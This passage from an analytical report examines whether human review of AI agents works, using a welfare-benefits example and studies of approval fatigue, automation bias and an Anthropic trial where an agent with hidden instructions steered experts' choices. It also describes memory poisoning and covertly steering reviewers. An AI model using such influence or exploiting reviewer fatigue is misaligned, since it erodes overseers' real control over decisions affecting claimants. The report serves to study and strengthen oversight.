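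To reduce deference to agents, IMDA recommends that reviewers have enough subject expertise to evaluate an agent's actions and be trained to recognise common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on outdated policies. It also notes that an agent's written chain of thought may not faithfully explain what the agent did. A caseworker who finds the reasoning convincing should therefore still check the wage record.

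The May version added advice on monitoring reviewers. IMDA recommends that organisations regularly audit whether oversight works, for example by tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It suggests that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and that a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue. It also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

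These are useful warning signs but, like the approval rate, they don't measure whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose two caseworkers each review 100 memos, 10 of which are wrong. One rejects the 10 wrong memos, and the other rejects 10 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 10 percent and may well take equally long, but the first has a catch rate of 100 percent and the second has a catch rate of zero.

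The recruitment company X0PA, another of IMDA's case studies, requires human approval at shortlisting and final selection. It shows recruiters the reasons for the agent's rankings and trains them to watch for weaknesses, such as misreading an unusual career path. Many of the employers in the ICO's recruitment report did less. The design is sensible, but the case study doesn't report how many wrong rankings recruiters corrected, so it isn't evidence that the design works.

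### Work at NIST and the ICO

NIST (2026) also announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, with requests for comments on agent security and on how to identify and authorise agents. It planned listening sessions from April about barriers to adopting AI in particular sectors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the security request included questions about human supervision, escalation and accountability.

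In its February announcement, NIST asked about human supervision but didn't require it, set approval points or tell organisations how to deal with fatigue or deference. The announcement was a consultation, so it doesn't support an agency's claim to follow "NIST's agent standards".

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) report on agentic AI, from January 2026, has a similarly limited status. According to Inside Privacy, the report states that it is not guidance. It uses four scenarios to explore how people might adopt agents over the next two to five years. It accompanies the ICO's work on a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The report cannot oblige an organisation to add an approval point, limit a reviewer's workload or test whether reviewers defer to the agent.

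The ICO's position is that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use, according to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026). The ICO also expects that agents could lead to more automated decision-making, which would bring more decisions under the UK safeguards.

Some of the risks it lists would be hard for a reviewer to see. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they include complex data flows that make systems less transparent, and attackers who insert false information into an agent's memory. If someone had planted a false employer in the welfare agent's memory, the caseworker might receive a consistent memo about wages the claimant never earned. She would need to check with the employer or the claimant to discover that the wages were false.

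### VITAL: human review as a control to validate

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a much more demanding approach for agents in drug development. They compared existing rules and standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, and found that these broadly agree on managing risk, monitoring systems and controlling changes, but don't set minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy or reconstructing its steps.

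Under VITAL, an organisation can't call an agent low-risk just because a person reviews its output. Human review is instead "specified as a control and validated" as part of the workflow. The organisation first scores the risk without counting any controls:

*R* = *A* × *r* × *t* × *p*

Here *A* is the agent's level on a ten-step scale, from retrieving information at 1 to changing its own behaviour over time at 10. The multiplier *r* rises from 1 to 1.5 as the agent's actions become harder to reverse, and *t* rises over the same range as its workings become harder to understand. The multiplier *p* rises from 1 to 3 as the possible effect on patients grows.

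In one worked example, an agent plans and carries out a study of how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. People approve the research question, the group of patients, the analysis plan and the final report, and the agent can only read the source data. It still starts at level 8 because it plans and executes a series of steps. Its work is transparent, easy to reverse and could affect patients only indirectly, so its score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10. That puts it in the high-risk category despite the human approvals.

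The welfare agent would probably start at level 8 too, because it plans an investigation and writes to claimants as well as making recommendations. The agency might prefer level 5, which is for systems that only recommend, on the grounds that a caseworker decides. Burugupalli and colleagues would also score what the agent could plausibly do if its controls failed. If its login allows it to stop payments, that risk would count towards the score even if the agent had been instructed not to stop them. An agency would have to replace the patient multiplier with one suited to benefits and set new thresholds.

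VITAL sets the amount of testing based on the risk before controls, then considers the risk that remains. This is stricter than the Canadian directive, under which mitigation measures can lower a system's level. VITAL also sets a minimum category for systems that affect patients' eligibility, partly so that "high human oversight" can't make them look safer than they are.

The organisation then has to test whether the reviewer could prevent harm. Burugupalli and colleagues count oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to step in. In their example, an agent ranks hospitals for a clinical trial. One component reads the trial's requirements correctly and another retrieves the right enrolment history, but the information they pass on omits each hospital's current capacity. The ranking looks reasonable, and a reviewer who sees only the ranking may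 have no way to notice the omission.

The welfare agency could run a similar test with a letter returned by the post office. If the return appears only in the agent's log and the memo says "no response", even a careful caseworker will probably miss it. IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short could make this worse unless the agency works out which facts a reviewer needs. Moving the approval earlier wouldn't be enough either, because a caseworker who approves the investigation at the start has little control over what the agent does next.

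The test establishes whether a caseworker could catch the error, which is necessary but doesn't show how often she would. She can still overlook the returned letter on her screen when she is busy. To estimate a catch rate, the agency would have to watch real caseworkers review cases with known errors.

VITAL is also only a proposal. Burugupalli and colleagues drew on 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts, then applied the framework to four tasks in drug development. They describe the multipliers as illustrative and call for research into whether different assessors reach the same results. Several of them work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, companies with a commercial interest in getting agents approved. The four examples show how to apply the framework but don't show whether reviewers who work under it catch more errors.

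### The documents compared

| Document and status | Must a reviewer exist? | Must conditions support good review? | Must evidence show that review catches errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary | Not for each case, though it calls for defined oversight processes | It calls for clear roles and responsibilities | It calls for assessment of the process but names no measure |
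| ISO/IEC 42001, published | Not always, according to Sprinto, if the organisation justifies its choice | Yes, including defined roles, training and escalation routes | Auditors want records that oversight took place |
| ISO/IEC 42105, draft in early 2026 | No, it is guidance | No, it is guidance | No, it is guidance |
| prEN 18229-3, draft with no legal effect yet | Nothing binding yet | Nothing binding yet, though headings include overload and training | Nothing binding yet, though one heading is "Testing for automation bias" |
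| IMDA's framework for agents, voluntary | Recommended at significant checkpoints | Recommended, including training, expertise and clear requests | It recommends audits based on override rates and response times, which don't reveal the catch rate |
| NIST's agent initiative, as announced in February 2026 | No | No | No |
| The ICO's agentic AI report, not guidance | No | No | No |
| VITAL, a research proposal | Depends on the workflow | Yes, including enough information, authority and time | It calls for tests of whether reviewers can see and contest failures |

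## How an agent's account of a case shapes the reviewer's decision

Most of these laws and standards work only if a careful reviewer can judge a recommendation from the case file. But the AI agent that makes the recommendation usually also writes the file. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that someone who gives an agent a goal also gives it discretion over how to pursue it. They call the difference between what the person asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". A reviewer who sees only the final memo may not know how wide that gap is.

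### From the goal to the memo

Suppose the claimant in the welfare case had a summer job. Under its rules, the agency reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every euro of monthly earnings above €340. From June to September she earned €2,400 a month and claimed no benefit. In the other eight months she earned nothing and received the benefit, so she owes the agency nothing.

The agency wants to find out whether it has paid her too much. To do this, the agent plans to compare her earnings with the income she declared. It searches the tax records, finds that she earned €9,600 in the year, and stops because that figure is enough to carry out the plan. It never requests the employer's monthly payroll, which would show when she earned the money.

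The agent then puts the tax record and her declarations in the case file but leaves out her payment history, which shows a four-month break in her claim. It divides €9,600 by 12 to get €800 a month. That is €460 above the threshold, which would reduce her benefit by €230 a month, or €1,840 over eight months. The agent writes to her but gets no reply because she is in hospital. According to its memo, she earned €800 a month, declared none of it and did not respond, so the agency should stop her payments and reclaim €1,840.

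A conscientious caseworker could spend half an hour checking this memo and find nothing wrong. The tax record does show €9,600, the deduction follows the rules, and the sums are right. The choice to divide by 12 created the debt, but it looks like simple arithmetic. An experienced caseworker might wonder when the claimant earned the money, but the file doesn't include that information.

The file contains neither the payment history nor the payroll, but the caseworker is more likely to discover the payment history. The agent opened it, so the agent's log should have an entry for it. The log has no entry for the payroll, which the agent never opened. Checking the memo against its own sources can show whether they support it, but not whether other sources would contradict it.

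Someone who uses AI to review research papers has to check for claims that the cited papers don't support and for conflicting evidence that the system overlooked, according to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists. Reading the cited papers is enough to find unsupported claims, but finding overlooked evidence takes a new search. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) describes a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant where users checked the sources behind an answer. They didn't check whether anyone had updated those sources in 2026, and nobody had.

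### Right by luck

An agent can also use a bad method and still get the right answer. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that gives agents ordinary research tasks and examines their outputs and logs. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. Its results were within the permitted margin, so it would have passed. But when the team reconstructed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

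The welfare agent could pass a test in the same way. Averaging a year's earnings gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every month. If the agency tested the agent on 200 claimants with steady jobs, it would see excellent results and might approve a method that fails for seasonal workers.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight consists of knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. For the caseworker, knowledge would mean understanding how the agent tends to fail, including by averaging. Observation would mean being able to see and interpret the intermediate steps, such as the division by 12. Control would let her or her manager require the agent to use monthly payroll data. Timely intervention would mean correcting the error before the payments stop, preferably before the letter goes out.

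A caseworker can't intervene to correct an averaging error that she doesn't know about and can't see. But Passi and Singh found that companies building agents concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly complain that guidelines and product messages urge users to "double-check" for mistakes, but users have almost none of the tools they would need to do so.

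Giving the caseworker the whole log wouldn't help much, because it could be too long to read for every memo. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents had to name the two US cities where presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

The biologists sometimes managed with far less. The lead researcher checked an analysis of how flies walk by looking at a graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate in a walking fly, so something has gone wrong if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn. A chart of the claimant's monthly earnings and benefit payments would expose the averaging error just as quickly, if the agent had collected the monthly figures. Even a good graph can mislead, though. The researcher described an error that shifts every label by one video frame but leaves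 the graph looking plausible.

This fieldwork shows how such failures happen but not how common they are. The lab was also looking for them and had more time to do so than a caseworker will.

### The Anthropic trial

Averaging the earnings was a mistake, but other choices, such as the deadline for a reply, have no single right answer. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, points out that people who work with agents usually assume they still make these choices themselves. Anthropic tested this assumption in a randomised trial and published it in October 2026. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the full account.

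They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service, which about 40 percent of its members had joined. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and would extend it only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. The board hadn't defined productivity. Each participant worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to make four choices before the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

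| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare their levels and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined the service | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
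| What to recommend | Extend the service | Discontinue it |

Both options in each row are defensible. But each analytical choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

For each decision by each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make a strong but honest case for that option, not to falsify anything, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants suspected this.

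Herdagdelen and colleagues found that participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time on the four analytical choices. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50 percent, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Their own preferences can't explain this gap, since the coin flips were independent of them.

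Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that in 77 percent of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39 percent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), although a group of 50 is too small to rule out a modest one.

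Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Leaving the agent out isn't necessarily dishonest, since people explaining a choice of method naturally give their reasons without saying where those reasons came from.

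However, this makes it harder to judge a review from the reviewer's written reasons. Singapore's framework suggests requiring such reasons for high-risk actions, and a European court might look for them when deciding whether a caseworker's involvement was more than symbolic. A caseworker who had simply adopted the memo's reasoning could write a fluent, sensible justification and sincerely believe it was her own. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully show how it influenced them.

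### A smaller effect on the final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on whether participants recommended extending or discontinuing the service. Its preference shifted that choice by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least that large would turn up about 7 times in 100.

The agent could also influence the recommendation through the analysis. Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the coin flips for the four earlier choices to predict each participant's extend-or-discontinue recommendation. They were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent figure. But the result makes sense, because an analyst who has accepted a particular measure, method, group of farms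 and weighting has mostly settled the estimate, and the recommendation follows from comparing that estimate with the board's threshold.

The same thing could easily happen in the welfare case. A caseworker might resist an agent that urged her to stop someone's payments. But if she has already accepted the agent's account that the claimant earned €800 a month and declared nothing, she may stop the payments and feel that the decision was entirely her own.

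### How much the trial proves

The 86 percent figure is probably higher than it would be with an ordinary agent, because the hidden instructions made this one take sides more firmly than it otherwise would. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and Cornelißen notes that nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A caseworker who has handled benefit claims for 15 years might be harder to sway. But the caseworker receives a finished memo, whereas the participants worked alongside the agent from the start and could have made any choice before it did.

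The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, so registering late is a real weakness. It is unlikely to explain a gap of 72 points. It matters more for the effect on the recommendation, because a slightly different analysis might have changed whether that effect was statistically significant.

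The trial's most important limit is that neither option was wrong, so it can't measure how often reviewers catch bad answers, as experiments with known bad answers can. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which advisers with a hidden aim steered people towards inferior options.

The study also doesn't show that participants should have ignored the agent. Of the 61 people recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. According to IT之家, 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. The agent may not explain all of the difference, because the comparison wasn't randomised, people who choose to work without AI may differ in other ways, and 55 percent of 11 people is only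 six. But the difference in serious flaws is large, and a reviewer who refused all help from the agent to stay independent could well make worse decisions.

A reviewer can follow an agent's good advice and still review the case properly. If the agent points out that a caseworker has counted the same payslip twice, she should correct the mistake. Deference means accepting a recommendation because the system made it, so a reviewer who weighs an argument and finds it convincing isn't deferring in that sense. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't tell how many of their participants were convinced and how many deferred.

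This might not matter for any one participant, because either option was defensible. But across the whole group, a coin flip settled most of the choices that were supposed to need an expert. If two deadlines for a claimant's reply are both reasonable, the agency should choose between them and be able to defend its choice, rather than end up with whichever one its agent happened to recommend.

Expertise may protect people better when there is a mistake to find. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports a study in which 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a company's hiring test for data scientists. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, but then finished less of the test. This is compatible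 with Anthropic's result. As Cornelißen points out, a review that looks only for errors will miss a choice between two sound options.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in a September 2026 report that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output (discussed in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). If trained analysts so often adopt a view chosen by coin flip, many caseworkers will fall short of this standard without knowing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but their trial tested neither idea.

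### Formal and real authority

In a November 2026 essay quoted by Heil, the management scholar Nicolai Foss uses the trial to argue that the person who approves a decision may not be the one who controls it. The essay borrows a distinction from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). Formal authority is the right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over it. A manager may have the right to approve an investment, but a subordinate who gathered and analysed all the information may effectively have decided. Foss applies this to agents, with the caveat that they aren't subordinates with incentives of their own in the usual sense.

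In the welfare case, the caseworker has complete formal authority, because no payment stops without her approval. But she knows the claimant only through the agent's work, so the agent has much of the real authority. Rules based on whether a reviewer can change the outcome mainly test formal authority. The British draft criteria also require her to consider the underlying data, but the agent chose those data.

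Foss names three conditions for oversight: expertise, independence of judgment, and effective authority, which includes time, access to information and freedom from pressure to approve. The trial is mainly relevant to independence. With Passi and Singh's four components, the caseworker could see what the agent did and stop it, but she might still begin from the agent's assumptions. In Foss's view, a reviewer who does this may provide little independent scrutiny, however conscientious the rest of the review is.

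In the trial, much of the real authority that the caseworkers lacked belonged to the researchers who wrote the agent's hidden instructions, rather than to the agent itself, and none of the participants knew this. The welfare agency's managers, or the company that sells the agent, could also write hidden instructions. An instruction to "use annual income where available" would look like a technical setting, yet it could create thousands of debts that caseworkers then approved one at a time.

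Not every instruction would have such an effect. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares coding agents with human researchers on a question about immigration. The human researchers' estimates shifted toward their own views, but two agents' estimates barely moved when a prompt gave them an anti-immigration view. Telling the welfare agent that fraud is common might therefore change less than telling it how to count earnings. An auditor should read instructions about method at least as carefully as those that sound biased.

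### Several reviewers, one model

Adding a second reviewer helps only if that reviewer catches errors the first one misses. If two caseworkers each independently miss half of the wrong memos, only a quarter will get past both (0.5 × 0.5). But if they read the same file and miss the same errors for the same reason, half will still get through, and the agency will have paid for a second review that caught nothing new. The second scenario is more realistic for the claimant with the summer job, since neither caseworker would see the payroll.

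Using the agent separately for each review might not help either. Herdagdelen and colleagues also ran the agent without any assigned preferences. According to Heil, it chose the same combination of approaches in 91 percent of 123 runs, although five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations. Foss argues that if three departments recommend the same investment after using the same AI system, they may be repeating its premises instead of confirming each other's judgment. The three human approvals might then rest on a single evaluation.

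This could be particularly harmful in an appeal. Suppose the claimant leaves hospital, finds her payments have stopped and asks for another review. A different official has the same agent summarise the case. The agent averages her earnings again, and the official reports that an independent check has confirmed the debt. The claimant is now worse off than before the appeal, because two officials appear to have reached the same conclusion.

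Agreement can be good, because an agency should treat similar claimants alike, and an agent that makes the same sound choice every time does this better than a dozen caseworkers with different habits. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, especially if they took the same training course and use the same manual. But the agency shouldn't count agreement between users of one model as extra evidence that the decision is right.

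Using a different model for the second review might help. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* found that when the two agents in the immigration study were given the same stated belief, the changes they made to their methods were almost entirely unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03 across 193 decisions. This result describes how the agents responded to a prompt and doesn't establish how often their ordinary choices coincide. Two different models could also both stop at the tax record. A second caseworker who phoned the claimant before opening the memo would be more likely to learn about the summer job.

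## How often reviewers catch wrong recommendations

To measure a catch rate, researchers need recommendations that they know are wrong. Anthropic's trial of judgment calls had no wrong answers, so it could not measure one. Several teams have given wrong recommendations to software testers and doctors, and child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania received some because of a technical fault. The catch rates range from about 14 percent to well over half.

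### When review removes more errors than it adds

Even a high catch rate doesn't guarantee that review helps, because reviewers also reject recommendations that are right. With an error rate *e*, a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*, the share of wrong decisions after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose the welfare agent writes 10,000 memos, each recommending that the agency stop someone's payments, and caseworkers approve or reject each one. The table shows the result for two imaginary offices.

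| | Inattentive office | Attentive office |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 5% | 2% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 13.6% | 80% |
| False override rate (*f*) | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong memos before review | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong memos rejected | 68 | 160 |
| Correct memos rejected | 95 | 98 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 527 | 138 |
| Approval rate | 98.4% | 97.4% |

These numbers are illustrative. Only the 13.6 percent comes from an experiment, which tested software commands. But they show how review can increase errors. The inattentive office ends up with 27 more than if it had approved everything, while the attentive office removes 62.

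The two approval rates differ by only one percentage point, and they would mislead a manager who had no other information. An approval rate is 1 − [*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*], so it depends on the sum of the errors removed and the errors added, while the benefit of review is the errors removed minus the errors added. The inattentive office rejected 163 memos. Its approval rate would be 98.4 percent whether all 163 had been wrong, leaving 337 errors, or all had been correct, leaving 663.

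With a false override rate of 1 percent, caseworkers need a catch rate above 19 percent to prevent more errors than they introduce when 5 percent of memos are wrong, and above 49 percent when 2 percent are wrong. Once the error rate falls below about 1 percent, no catch rate is high enough. If only 50 of the 10,000 memos were wrong, a caseworker who caught all 50 but rejected 1 percent of the correct memos would remove 50 errors and add about 100.

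An agency can also weight errors by the harm they do. If wrongly stopping a benefit does *k* times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, review reduces harm when *kec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. In the inattentive office, this means *k* must be above 1.4. Most people would probably put *k* much higher, since losing a benefit can mean losing the rent money. Even this office's review might therefore be worth having, although it would still leave 432 people wrongly without their benefit.

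The formula works for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. When the answer is an amount, *c* should count only the errors that reviewers correct, because a reviewer can reject a wrong figure and replace it with another wrong one. For example, a caseworker might replace a debt of €1,840 with one of €1,200 when the claimant owes nothing.

### Approval fatigue among software testers

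The catch rate of 13.6 percent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would make most of these permission decisions instead of the user, and published the tests behind the change.

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran. Only 143 testers (14 percent) blocked the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

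The testers also caught very little that the check had missed. They blocked 6 commands that the check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that they approved. Having these testers review the commands that the check allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. They might have done better with fewer prompts to read, though, because each one would have stood out more.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop reflects approval fatigue, since someone who has approved fifty harmless commands has learned that approving is safe. Part of the drop might instead come from testers who may have been careless from the start, because those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

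People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Welfare memos are more like plans than single commands, because they take longer to read and there are fewer of them. However, the rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because many who reject a plan probably just want something different, and nobody knows how many bad plans users accept.

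The study is limited evidence about human review. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to show that permission prompts work badly. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a destroyed database would have had no consequences for them, and they judged commands rather than decisions about people. Anthropic also gives no false override rate for the testers or the check in this experiment, so readers cannot tell how much useful work either would have blocked.

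Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated check. Another model graded the harm, and users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

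Reviewers can approve wrong recommendations for reasons other than fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. A welfare agency that wants a high catch rate should therefore pay attention to how many screens a caseworker has to open to reject a memo.

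### Professionals who followed fair and unfair advice equally

Some reviewers reject many recommendations but still provide little protection. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending.

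The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. They then trained models to predict who would do well. Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between two of these people at a time, as if hiring or lending to them. Each professional made 12 choices and earned more if someone they chose performed well.

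About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when a model's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

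A regulator looking for rubber-stamping would find no sign of it here, but the professionals' independence didn't improve their choices. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time, yet those who had a model earned no more than those who didn't, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice. However, the models had an advantage because the researchers had trained them on the same 528 applicants.

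The formula shows that indiscriminate rejection can add many wrong decisions. If a reviewer rejects the same share *r* of right and wrong recommendations, then *c* and *f* both equal *r*, and the share of wrong decisions becomes *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*). This is higher than the share with no review whenever the system is right more than half the time. A caseworker who rejected a tenth of memos at random would raise an error rate of 5 percent to 14 percent.

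Even a model that people followed loosely could cause discrimination. Professionals who chose alone slightly favoured women. With the fair model, that gap disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The model pushed every choice in the same direction, while the professionals overrode it for varying reasons. An effect that changes one choice in twenty is almost impossible for the person choosing to notice, but it adds up over thousands of applicants. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

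Other hiring studies have found much closer agreement with biased advice. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, even when that bias was moderate. Norton (2026) reports a rate of 90 percent in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. These are press accounts, but the large gap between 90 and 55 percent suggests that the task matters a good deal.

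Reviewers who judge cases one at a time are also badly placed to catch discrimination. If two applicants are equally qualified, choosing either is reasonable. The discrimination shows only when someone counts several hundred choices and finds that the same group keeps being passed over.

### Doctors who see a wrong diagnosis

Medicine has some of the best experiments with planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

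Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those who received some altered ones. The groups' broader reasoning scores were 84.9 and 73.3 percent, respectively. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the doctors with altered recommendations were right about 62 percent of the time on the other three. They resisted many of the errors, but training didn't prevent all of them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the right answers probably came from doctors who never saw the wrong advice.

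Radiologists did considerably worse in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

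The least experienced readers corrected 19.8 percent of the wrong suggestions but also gave a wrong rating in 20.3 percent of the cases where the suggestion was right. With a system that is wrong 30 percent of the time, they would be wrong in about 38 percent of cases, and the most experienced readers in about 29 percent. Only the most experienced group would do better than the system alone, and only slightly. A real product should make fewer errors than this simulated one, so it would be even harder to improve on.

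A doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI may have made it independently, because difficult cases mislead both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested this with 13 family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. An AI assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them.

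When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who couldn't. Most of the matching errors might therefore have happened anyway, and the 17-point gap was not statistically significant. The assistant helped overall, as the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. Cusacovich and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes the assistant, chose unusually hard cases.

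Studies that isolate the errors an AI causes tend to find fewer of them. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 pathology experiment, found automation bias "in its purest form" in about 7 percent of cases, while AI generally improved people's performance. It also found that time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent but did make people lean further towards wrong output. The sample contained few of these errors, so the experiment could easily have missed a change in their frequency.

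### Whether the pair beats the machine

Research on people working with AI often compares them with people working alone. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI assistant. But an agency deciding whether to have a caseworker review its AI agent's recommendations needs to compare the agent's results with and without a reviewer.

According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments found that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate improvement. But the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the loss was clearest in decision-making tasks. In some of the experiments the better of the two was the human, so the 0.23 figure isn't a direct estimate of how a reviewer affects an AI's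 error rate.

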